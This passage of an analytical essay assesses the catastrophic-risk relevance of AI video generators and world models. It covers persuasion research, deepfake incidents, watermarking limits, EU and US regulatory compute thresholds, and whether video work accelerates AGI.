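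Studies of generated and misleading footage have mostly found that video has a limited advantage over other formats. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared a generated video about foreign policy with a long text, the same kind of text with generated pictures, and a short summary. The researchers expected the video to be the most persuasive, but it shifted policy preferences about as much as the plain long text and slightly less than the text with pictures. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims about the missing airliner MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, using text, generated still images, or real video taken out of context. The video was more credible and engaging only for the claims about Ukraine.

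Attacks on a named person may be different. PsyPost described experiments with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes (fake footage of real people) hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who recognised the clips as fake. The clips had small visual glitches and used voice actors, so newer deepfakes might do more damage.

### Conversation persuades more than either

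The strongest evidence on AI persuasion now comes from text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a language model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the language models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

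The models wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models no longer had any lead over debaters who had since received coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Claims predicted persuasion whether or not they were true, and participants were poor at telling which were false.

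This puts short clips at a disadvantage for persuasion. A 30-second video holds about 75 spoken words, a quarter of one reply from the language model. Even a live, talking avatar would have trouble matching the text version. Six replies of 294 words take about 12 minutes to say aloud at a normal pace, which would leave the other person about two minutes to speak in a typical 14-minute conversation. Reading the same words takes seven or eight minutes. A face might add enough trust to make up for the lost speed, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether people or machines would gain more from it.

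Video systems can get some of this ability from language models. In *CogenPVG* (2026), a team of AI agents plans and criticises a persuasive video before a generator makes it. Thirty-six people judged 360 pairs, each matching one of these videos with one from a rival method, but the study did not compare the videos with their scripts alone. As with Sora 2's exam answers, much of the skill may come from the language model.

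The effects of conversation also fade. The shift from talking to the models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at follow-up, which for most participants was about ten months later. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas people online can leave the conversation whenever they like. More support doesn't always lead to more action, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a fact-heavy style raised support for a petition almost three times as much as other styles did, but was no better at getting people to sign.

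### A false order or a false attack

It may be enough to start a war if a few people briefly believe that something has happened, even if nobody's politics change. Video had its clearest advantage over text in making people believe that events had happened.

Real cases so far have been minor. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video on a broadcaster's website in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, Ukrainian officials had warned of such a trick, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video in reply. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a brief dip in American share prices.

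False text has had comparable effects. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 1% before recovering within minutes. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

Survey experiments can simulate one route to war, in which an angry public pushes its government to retaliate. Of the studies above, *Let's Get Reel* comes closest to testing this, and it found no advantage for generated video over well-written text. But a survey can't reproduce the position of an officer with ten minutes to decide, so the more frightening route, in which a clip fools commanders, remains conjecture.

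Existing military safeguards are a good reply to that version. Nuclear forces authenticate orders with codes, so a general who sees the president on a screen still needs the code. Warning of an attack comes from satellites and radar. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the sensors directly, found no missiles and stood down. The false alarm came through the military's own system, which made it more convincing than a clip on social media, but officers still exposed it within minutes by checking a second source.

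The reply is weaker for events that radar can't detect, such as a massacre in a border village, a chemical attack or the killing of a prisoner. Phone footage may be the first evidence of these, and sometimes the only evidence for days. Governments can usually wait that long to check, but a commander who has lost contact with headquarters may not be able to. The worst case would combine a convincing clip with a cyberattack that cuts the lines needed to verify it. Language-model agents, which could help carry out the cyberattack, would matter more to that plan than the clip. A clip could also make accidental clashes between uncrewed forces harder to calm by misleading people on one side about what the other side's machines had just done.

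### Fraud against institutions that others depend on

Criminals have already used generated video to commit fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million.

That is a large theft, but it would take 4,000 like it to reach even $100 billion. Thieves have also stolen more through this kind of fraud without faking anyone's face or voice. In 2016, thieves who had hacked into Bangladesh's central bank stole $81 million by sending written payment instructions over the SWIFT network.

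Attackers who use generated video to steal access are more likely to cause a catastrophe than those who use it to steal money. A caller who looks like the head of engineering might get a control-room operator to reset a password or switch off an alarm. Attackers have already obtained password resets by telephone. They reportedly got past the IT help desk this way in the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, which cost the casino company around $100 million. Extending this from a casino to a national grid is conjecture, and there is a simple defence. The operator can hang up and call back on a known number, or ask a second person to approve the change. Some organisations will have skipped these checks because seeing a colleague's face used to be enough proof of identity.

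### When people stop believing real footage

Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them, because politicians caught on camera can claim that a real recording is fake. Scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been ill and out of sight for months when he appeared in a New Year video at the end of 2018. Opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later a group of soldiers attempted a coup, citing the speech as one of their reasons. Analysts found no good evidence that the video was fake.

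Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support if the evidence was a written report, but not if it was video. The experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available. Repeating them would show whether people now excuse politicians caught on video too, which would mean that generated footage has already weakened a check on the powerful.

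It is less clear how this could kill people on a large scale. People might disbelieve a real evacuation warning, or a government might dismiss real footage of an atrocity and carry on. Both seem possible, but before film, societies functioned by trusting particular witnesses, newspapers and officials, and they could rely on them more heavily again. If trust fell suddenly during an epidemic or a war, I would worry more about people ignoring real footage than about the fakes themselves.

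### What influence campaigns have used

OpenAI's October 2026 account of two influence campaigns suggests that professional propagandists are not using video heavily, as we would expect them to if it were the obvious tool for mass deception. The Russian campaign, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, targeted Latin America with invented reports, forged emails and fake audio, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

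They also set up a think tank whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*, the staff seem to have produced most of its original content.

The best-documented success was a stunt in Peru. By the operators' account, they posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one event, a Polish outlet reported it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament reacted by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI put the operation in category 5 of 6 on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far such campaigns spread, and had not disrupted one at that level before. The operators also took credit for things they hadn't done.

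The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI rated the articles category 4 and the campaign's social media comments category 2. Placing stories in publications that already had readers worked much better than posting comments under fake names.

An earlier Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August, followed a similar plan. It promoted a supposed research institute and used no dramatic deepfakes, according to *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026). The institute's website listed experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never heard of the institute.

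Some campaigns do use generated video. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made clips with other companies' tools and posted them on YouTube. OpenAI's evidence is biased toward text, because it sees what people do with its own products and ChatGPT is mainly for text. A campaign that used only another company's video generator might never come to its attention. The evidence is good on what makes campaigns spread, but weaker on how common fake video is.

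The difficulty of reaching a large audience also limits the harm from generated video. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness. Someone can make a thousand clips cheaply, but few people will see most of them. This protection is weakest in a crisis, when millions of people are searching for footage of one event and news editors are in a hurry.

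### Watermarks and their limits

OpenAI used several methods to identify videos made by Sora. A visible watermark shows viewers that a clip is AI-generated. Signed metadata attached to the file under the C2PA standard records where the clip came from. Fingerprinting lets OpenAI compare a suspicious clip with videos Sora has produced. After artists complained that the visible watermark got in their way, OpenAI let paying users download clips without it but kept the metadata.

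Each method has a weakness. Someone can crop out a visible mark, or film the screen to get a copy without the metadata. Fingerprints only help with the company's own clips. Invisible watermarks, which alter the pixels slightly, survive more handling, but anyone running a freely downloadable model such as Alibaba's Wan2.2 can leave them out. Watermarks can therefore identify some fakes but can't confirm that an unmarked clip is real.

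Detection software is supposed to catch the rest. *RobustSora* (2025) tests detectors on generated clips with their watermarks removed, which is sensible because a detector may have learned to spot little besides the watermark. Detection is harder still when fakes are rare. Suppose people upload a million clips on the night of a border clash, and 100 are fakes of the fighting. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real clips would flag 95 fakes and almost 10,000 real ones. Fewer than one flagged clip in a hundred would be fake, and the real ones could include evidence of an attack.

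Accurate labels don't always help. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, Hedrih (2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were just as persuasive with an "AI-generated" label, even though most participants believed the label. That isn't unreasonable, because an argument about paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. A label should matter more for footage of an explosion, which is valuable only as evidence, but the deepfakes that hurt politicians' reputations suggest that some of the damage can remain.

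Having officials sign real messages is more practical than expecting everyone else to spot fake ones. An army can also teach its soldiers to ignore any order that arrives as a video, however real it looks. That works for people in an organisation with its own communication channels, but not for a frightened public watching phone footage.

### Different in kind from text, or only in degree

Generated video differs from text only in degree as a way to change opinions. Conversational language models are better at it than video because they can answer objections and one system can talk to a million people at once.

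Video comes closer to differing in kind from text when it is used as evidence. Anyone could always write a false report, so people learned to ask who wrote it. A recording was some proof in itself, and cheap generators take that proof away. Forgers could already edit film and stage scenes, but this took skill, time and money, which limited how many fakes could appear on the day of a crisis. Now anyone can produce one within minutes of an event, before reporters arrive.

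The effect of generated video on viewers matters for catastrophic risk mainly where someone with the power to do great harm would act quickly on footage alone. An assessor can look for such people directly. A grid operator who resets passwords after a video call is a bigger weakness than any number of voters watching fake clips, and the fix is to confirm the request by calling a known phone number. In the developer's system, the abilities to examine are copying a real person's face and voice, doing it live, and producing output without a watermark. A system that combined all three with a language model good at conversation would deserve much more concern than one that makes silent 15-second clips of invented people.

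## Decide which rules apply

The developer of a video generator or world model may have to give regulators a full safety assessment, some paperwork or nothing. Under most current laws and proposals, this depends on how much computation was used to train the model and what the model can produce. Legislators wrote these tests mainly with language models in mind. The tests work tolerably for ordinary video generators but badly for models that control robots.

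### The European test

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, meaning models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to apply to a particular model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it meets both conditions:

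- its training took more than 10²³ FLOP
- it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one arithmetic step on a pair of numbers. The Commission chose 10²³ because training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many. Its draft had proposed 10²² and mentioned only text and images, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts.

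The Commission has reservations about including video. It thinks language gives a model a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output, because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. But it thinks a model that can turn any description into footage is flexible enough to count.

A model above the compute threshold is excluded if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it can be included if it is unusually general. The European Commission's examples of models excluded even at 10²⁴ FLOP include those that only play chess or video games, only model weather or physical systems, or only sharpen images. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

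Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties do little about catastrophic risk. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it can also designate smaller models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the risks.

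Only general-purpose models can enter the higher category, so the safety duties don't apply to other models, however large they are.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission didn't name the companies, so it is unclear whether any of them make video models.

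### How much computation video models take

The Commission suggests estimating training compute C from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the training used. One of its examples is an image generator with a billion parameters that took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% use, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

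The companies behind the leading video generators don't publish such figures. Matthias Plappert, of the investment firm Factorial Funds, estimated in 2024 that training the first Sora took at least a month on 4,200 to 10,500 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Under the Commission's assumptions for that chip (989 trillion operations per second, 50% use), a month comes to 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites the Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3 405B, a Meta language model from the same year.

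| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to |
| --- | --- |
| About 10²³ | The image generator in the Commission's example, and the EU's line for a general-purpose model |
| 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ | The first Sora, on Plappert's estimate |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's line for presumed systemic risk |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3 405B |
| 10²⁶ | The line in California's law and in the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act |

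If these estimates are roughly right, Sora took between a seventh and a third as much computation as a large language model of its time. They are too rough to show whether Sora was above or below the EU's higher threshold, and both models are now old. Compute is also a weak guide to danger, because a more efficient design can reach the same abilities with less of it.

### A text-to-video generator

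Suppose a start-up trains a text-to-video generator on 3,000 H100 chips for 30 days. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model is general-purpose but below the systemic-risk threshold. If the company trains the next version on three times as many chips, also for 30 days, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company has to notify the Commission.

The company can argue that the new model doesn't match the most advanced models, but the text doesn't specify which models to compare it with. A top-ranked video generator matches the most advanced models at making video and is far behind the best language models at nearly everything else. I think the more natural reading is a comparison with all general-purpose models, which would exempt most pure video generators. The company can't use its filters to argue for an exemption, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage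 systemic risk and won't accept them as evidence that a model has none.

If a developer builds a video network from a language model's weights, the compute used to train the language model counts towards the video network's total. If Google built Gemini Omni from the weights of a Gemini language model that was already over 10²⁵, Omni is over it too, however little compute its video training used. A separate prompt rewriter doesn't add to the video network's total, but it is very likely a general-purpose model itself, which brings separate duties for its developer.

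### An interactive world model

Suppose a user of an interactive world model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP types a description of a place and then walks around in it with the arrow keys. This looks like text-to-video with user control added, so the model probably counts as general-purpose. If the user instead starts from a photograph and types nothing, the model generates video but not from text, so a literal reading of the rule of thumb excludes it.

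Two of the Commission's excluded examples seem close to this model, but neither fits. One is a model that plays games, whereas this model generates the world that someone plays in. The other is a physics model with a narrow subject, and this model might simulate a kitchen, a flooded street or a battlefield. The guidelines don't settle whether simulating many different places counts as a wide range of tasks or as one task done many times.

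A latent world model that outputs only lists of numbers fails the output test. Even if its training took 10²⁶ FLOP, the rules could apply to it only through the exception for unusually general models.

The rules can also apply to a simulator that its developer never sells. Under the guidelines, a general-purpose model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it provides to others. A robotaxi company that trained and tested its cars in its own simulator could therefore have duties for the simulator, provided that it offered rides in the EU and the simulator was general-purpose. This is about the only way these rules would cover flawed simulators that could make a whole fleet skid.

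### A robot world-action model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for it as a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If a robot maker downloads a video model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and spends another 10²³ FLOP training it on recordings of robot arms, it has used only a thirtieth of the original compute, so it has no provider duties for the model.

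But if the original developer never published its compute and the robot maker can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The robot maker's 10²³ exceeds that, so it becomes a provider, though its duties cover only what it changed. The same robot maker using the same model would not be a provider if it could find out the original compute.

A robot maker that trains its own model from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP faces a different uncertainty, because motor commands aren't on the list of outputs that bring a model under the rules. A world-action model also predicts video, often from a written instruction, so the rules might cover it. But the fastest version of DreamZero never produces a clear video. Read literally, the rules could exclude it for that reason, which would be perverse because the missing video also makes the robot harder to oversee.

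The robot itself comes under other rules. The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems according to their use, including AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery. The National Law Review reports that legislators have postponed those duties until August 2, 2028. The regulation that postponed them also amends the EU's separate Machinery Regulation (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a robot maker has to check both. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that people use only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover what seems the most plausible route from world models to mass casualties.

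### California and Congress

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law of its kind. The law covers foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its strictest category, the frontier model, starts at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

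The definition doesn't restrict output types, so a model that produces video or motor commands can qualify if it was trained with enough compute. All three example models are far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and so is the estimate for Sora. A merged product is the most likely to qualify, since a language model trained past the threshold would still be over it after being taught to make video.

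Even a robot model above the threshold would fit the law awkwardly. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons, a model evading control, or unsupervised conduct that is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder if a person did it. A hundred cars skidding on the same wet morning would not fit any of these categories well. In a finding reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators accept that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

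*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before Congress in early December 2026. None is law, and any that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, would set no binding federal safety standards. The definitions in her office's July version closely follow California's, including the three-part test and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a video or robot model would get the same result under both. Trahan has since revised the bill, so a developer should check whether the new version keeps those definitions.

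Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That liability could matter a great deal to robot makers, whose models can injure someone without anyone intending it. For both bills, a developer needs to check the compute threshold, any list of outputs, and whether the regulator can add models below the threshold.

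A smaller proposal doesn't seem to depend on compute. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House announced in September. It would have a federal standards agency write guidelines on how organisations should track and monitor AI agents, which might well include a robot's planner.

### Rules for the model or rules for its use

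Zhang and colleagues favour safeguards tied to where and how people use a system. The same model might draw concept art for an architect or guide a forklift, which could crush someone. They therefore want stricter rules as a system comes closer to physical action or to simulations on which safety depends. A robot should keep a time-stamped record of what it sensed, inferred and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident and work out who was responsible. Existing safety regimes should keep requiring field tests until someone develops reliable tests for learned simulators.

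They also point out that American export controls have focused on computing power and, briefly, model weights, although an advantage in world models may depend just as much on data from physical machines. The robot maker's case supports them, since counting FLOP gave two answers for one robot. Their institute has received money from Google and NVIDIA, and Li runs World Labs, so they may have an interest in rules on use, which put more of the burden on the companies that deploy models. Their argument still seems right for robots and cars.

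Europe already regulates some uses of video regardless of how much computation the model took. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, people have had to label deepfakes since August 2, and since December 2 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

Rules on use work less well once a developer has published a model's weights. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine, which can be dangerous before anyone knows what aircraft it will go into. A regulator can inspect a company that puts a downloaded world model into delivery drones, but not an armed group that puts the same model into drones carrying explosives, and that use becomes visible only once the drones are in the air. The Commission can order a developer to recall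 a model from the market, but that doesn't remove copies from other people's computers. Checks on such a model therefore have to happen before publication to be useful.

EU law currently gives a developer who publishes a model under a free and open licence fewer documentation duties than one who sells access, unless the model has systemic risk. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might miss the models that matter, because good steering may not take that much compute.

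World models are also harder to make safe before release than language models. A chatbot can learn to refuse dangerous questions, but a model that predicts how a drone will move between buildings has no equivalent requests to refuse, because its predictions are the same whatever the drone carries. The developer could test how well the model steers before publishing it, but the main choice would then be whether to publish it at all.

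I would still want that test for any published model that people could adapt to control vehicles or drones, whatever its training compute. The test should include a small amount of further training, because buyers will do that anyway. Meta's V-JEPA 2 could control a robot arm only after such training, so testing the model as published would have missed that ability.

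## Ask whether work on video and world models makes AI as a whole more dangerous

Even a harmless video app can bring forward or delay dangerous AI elsewhere, because it uses chips, money and researchers, and its developer may learn things that help build other systems. The concern is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can do with their minds. The effect of video work on AGI depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used and on whether AGI needs a model of the physical world.

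### Chips used up and money brought in

When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, some people who worry about AI risk were pleased. They think catastrophe is most likely to come from language models that automate AI research. Video generation can use almost any amount of computing power, and chips that are generating video aren't training stronger language models.

Others who shared the worry drew the opposite conclusion. Video can earn money, and robots built on the same research could earn much more. An AI company that also ran a social network would have political influence it could use to resist a pause in AI development. And if language models turned out not to lead to AGI, the company would still have another way to pursue it.

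Simple arithmetic sets the lost chips against the extra money. Suppose a company gives a share s of its chips to video, and the money from video lets it enlarge its whole stock of chips by a fraction g. Compared with a company that never touched video, the chips left for everything else are

(1 + g) × (1 − s)

This is more than 1 only if g is greater than s / (1 − s). If video takes 10% of the chips, it has to bring in enough money to increase the company's total supply of chips by more than 11% before it speeds up the rest of the company's work. That has been hard lately because companies can't turn money into chips quickly. Axios reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power when OpenAI gave up Sora. On this point, the people who welcomed Sora 2 have the stronger argument over a few months, but they may not over several years, as new chip orders arrive.

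The delay is small in any case. The Sora app lasted about seven months after the launch of Sora 2. If it had used 10% of OpenAI's chips throughout (an invented figure, since the real one isn't public), and research slowed in proportion, OpenAI would have lost about three weeks. That estimate is probably too high, because research rarely speeds up in proportion to the chips. The lost weeks would delay AGI only if OpenAI was going to get there first. If a rival was ahead, they would only make the race less close, which might leave the leader more time for safety work.

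### Why OpenAI ended Sora

The end of Sora is a fair test of both positions, because OpenAI had to decide what to do with the chips. It announced the closure on March 24, 2026. A spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power as background, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that the company also spoke of trade-offs on products that are expensive to run. OpenAI planned to use the computing power for coding tools and business customers, a strategy close to Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*.

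So Sora did divert chips that OpenAI wanted for language models, particularly for coding. Selling a coding tool is not the same as research, but it earns money for more chips, and a model that writes software can do part of an AI researcher's job. Closing Sora probably made dangerous language-model abilities arrive very slightly sooner.

The sceptics were wrong about influence, at least in this case. Sora reached the top of the App Store soon after its launch, but copyright holders objected and the social network closed within a year, too soon to give anyone lasting political power. The sceptics were right about the second route. OpenAI closed the part of its video work that used chips for entertainment and kept its researchers on simulation for robots. Anyone who liked Sora 2 because it wasted computing power has lost that benefit and still has reason to worry about the research.

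These are the company's own explanations, and it might have dropped a product with copyright trouble and high running costs anyway. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, relying on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the aim was to move resources to more profitable investments, which fits the other accounts.

### The case that AGI needs world models

OpenAI's *Sora*, published when the company first showed the model in February 2024, describes models that can understand and simulate the real world as "an important milestone for achieving AGI". The technical report from the same day, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), calls scaling up video generators a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. OpenAI's *Sora 2* acknowledges that the model makes many mistakes but takes it as evidence that more scaling will bring simulation closer to reality. None of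 these documents explains why a system would have to simulate the world to be generally intelligent.

Google DeepMind's reason is that agents need a wide range of realistic places to practise. Its earlier agents each mastered one environment, such as chess or Go, and Google's *Project Genie* argues that AGI has to cope with the diversity of the real world.

Another reason is that some knowledge is hard to put into words. Most people can see how far a full mug will tilt before it spills, but few could write down a rule. In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that video captures this sort of physical information, and that developers have used it far less than text. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist, argues that there must be much more to intelligence than language, because young children and animals learn quickly and robustly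 without it.

Yann LeCun's argument is the most developed, and it is awkward for OpenAI. In the interview by LeCun and Manyika, he starts from what a model has to predict. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because there are only perhaps 100,000 of them. Now take a small video frame of 256 × 256 pixels, each with three colour values that can take 256 levels. The number of possible frames is

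256^(256 × 256 × 3) ≈ 10^473,000

and no model can list a probability for each. Most of the differences between these frames are also things that nobody could predict, such as which leaf moves first. Scientists deal with this by leaving details out. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, and ignores where every single molecule is. LeCun wants machines that learn which details to ignore and predict only the rest.

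That describes a latent world model, the kind LeCun's company builds. Diffusion models such as Sora don't need the list of probabilities, since they only have to produce one plausible clip, but they still have to draw every leaf. If LeCun is right, ever larger video generators are the wrong way to reach AGI, and someone worried about AGI should pay more attention to Meta's V-JEPA 2 than to any app that makes clips.

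LeCun says he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well on text. Learning from video turned out to be much harder.

### Levine's explanation of why text worked

Text predictors learned to write essays, explain chemistry and repair software. Video predictors, which learn in a similar way from data that shows far more of the physical world, mostly learned to make video. Levine (2025), in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, tries to explain the difference. (This is Sergey Levine, the robotics researcher whose median estimate for household robots was five years.)

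Levine suggests that language models may have got their mind-like abilities by copying some of what people had already learned about the world and written down. He describes this as a very indirect way of scanning human brains. Many people instead see a simple learning rule produce these abilities and conclude that the mind must work by a similar rule, much as scientists accept Hooke's law of springs because it is simple and predicts well.

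When a page of school algebra ends "so x = 4", somebody worked out the 4 before writing it, and a model that can predict such answers on page after page has learned some of the method. Footage of a ball rolling off a table shows physics but doesn't record anyone reasoning about it. A network can learn to continue that footage convincingly and still be unable to solve a new problem. Levine compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of things outside. On Levine's account, the models see shadows of human thought, and these have turned out to be more useful to a learner than direct footage of the world.

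Levine gave a related reason in the interview with Patel. A learner trying to predict everything a camera sees through a window could study how pedestrians behave in crowds, or it could spend decades on the ice particles in the clouds and never reach the pedestrians. With text, a person has already selected what matters. LeCun would agree with most of this, and both men conclude that a learner has to ignore things, but they differ on how it finds out what to ignore. LeCun proposes a training method that drops whatever is unpredictable, while Levine thinks the learner needs a task. Someone who knows they will soon have to play tennis knows what to look for when watching it, and would learn more about the game than someone who watched a year of sport without a purpose.

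If Levine is right, a video model that only makes clips will remain much less capable than a language model, however many chips it gets. In that case, the video models that do become capable will be those that developers put inside an agent with a task.

Levine's account faces decent objections. Quanta Magazine describes an MIT team that uses Plato's cave against him, arguing that language models and vision models are converging on a similar internal picture because both see shadows of the same world. If so, training on video might eventually produce the same abilities as training on text. But knowing which things resemble each other is much less than knowing how to solve algebra problems. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took Google's Veo 3 results as a sign that video models may follow the path of language models, which picked up skills such as multiplication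 that nobody had trained them for. He expects this to lead to very capable robot agents. Yet reasoning was the weakest part of those results, and the biggest gains on mazes and puzzles since then have come from training on tasks with checkable answers, not from more footage.

A more serious objection is that copying people may have been only an easy way for language models to start, and need not limit them. They also practise on programs and proofs that a computer can check, as LeCun himself points out, and there they can find solutions that nobody wrote down.

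### Where the money and the progress went in 2026

Investors put billions of dollars into world-model startups such as World Labs and LeCun's AMI Labs within a year, according to Palazzolo and Hornstein's *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*. World Labs raised $1 billion in February from investors including the rival chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, and in September AMD agreed to buy the company with AMD shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. The Indian Express adds that Amazon was in talks to buy the world-model company Decart and that the carmaker Rivian had bought another, Third Dimension, to test self-driving software.

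These sums are large, but small compared with spending on language models. Before the AMD deal, Quartz called world models a side bet next to the tens of billions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were putting into language models.

Some of the money may also end up helping language models. World Labs had already worked with AMD to make its models train and run efficiently on AMD's chips, and AMD says the purchase will help shape its future technology. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) treats the deal as a new part of AMD's competition with Nvidia. If AMD's chips get better as a result, language-model companies can buy them too, which would add to g in the arithmetic above for the whole industry.

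Progress in 2026 was less evenly spread than the investment. In 2025 Levine told Patel that the best coding assistants could write most of a fairly simple change to a program. By November 2026 METR's time horizons had reached 27 hours, measured largely on the kind of software work that makes up much of AI research. No system built mainly on video has shown comparable ability.

Language models reached their current abilities without the kind of world model LeCun or DeepMind has in mind, but results on software tasks can't show whether a machine could run a kitchen without such a model.

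Robotics has borrowed heavily from language models. Physical Intelligence, for example, built its robot model on Gemma, an open Google model. Language models have gained less in return. Patel cites a Google DeepMind researcher's observation that training a language model on images and video doesn't seem to make it much better at text tasks.

### What follows on each road to AGI

| If AGI comes from | Effect of work on video and world models | Work to watch most closely |
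| --- | --- | --- |
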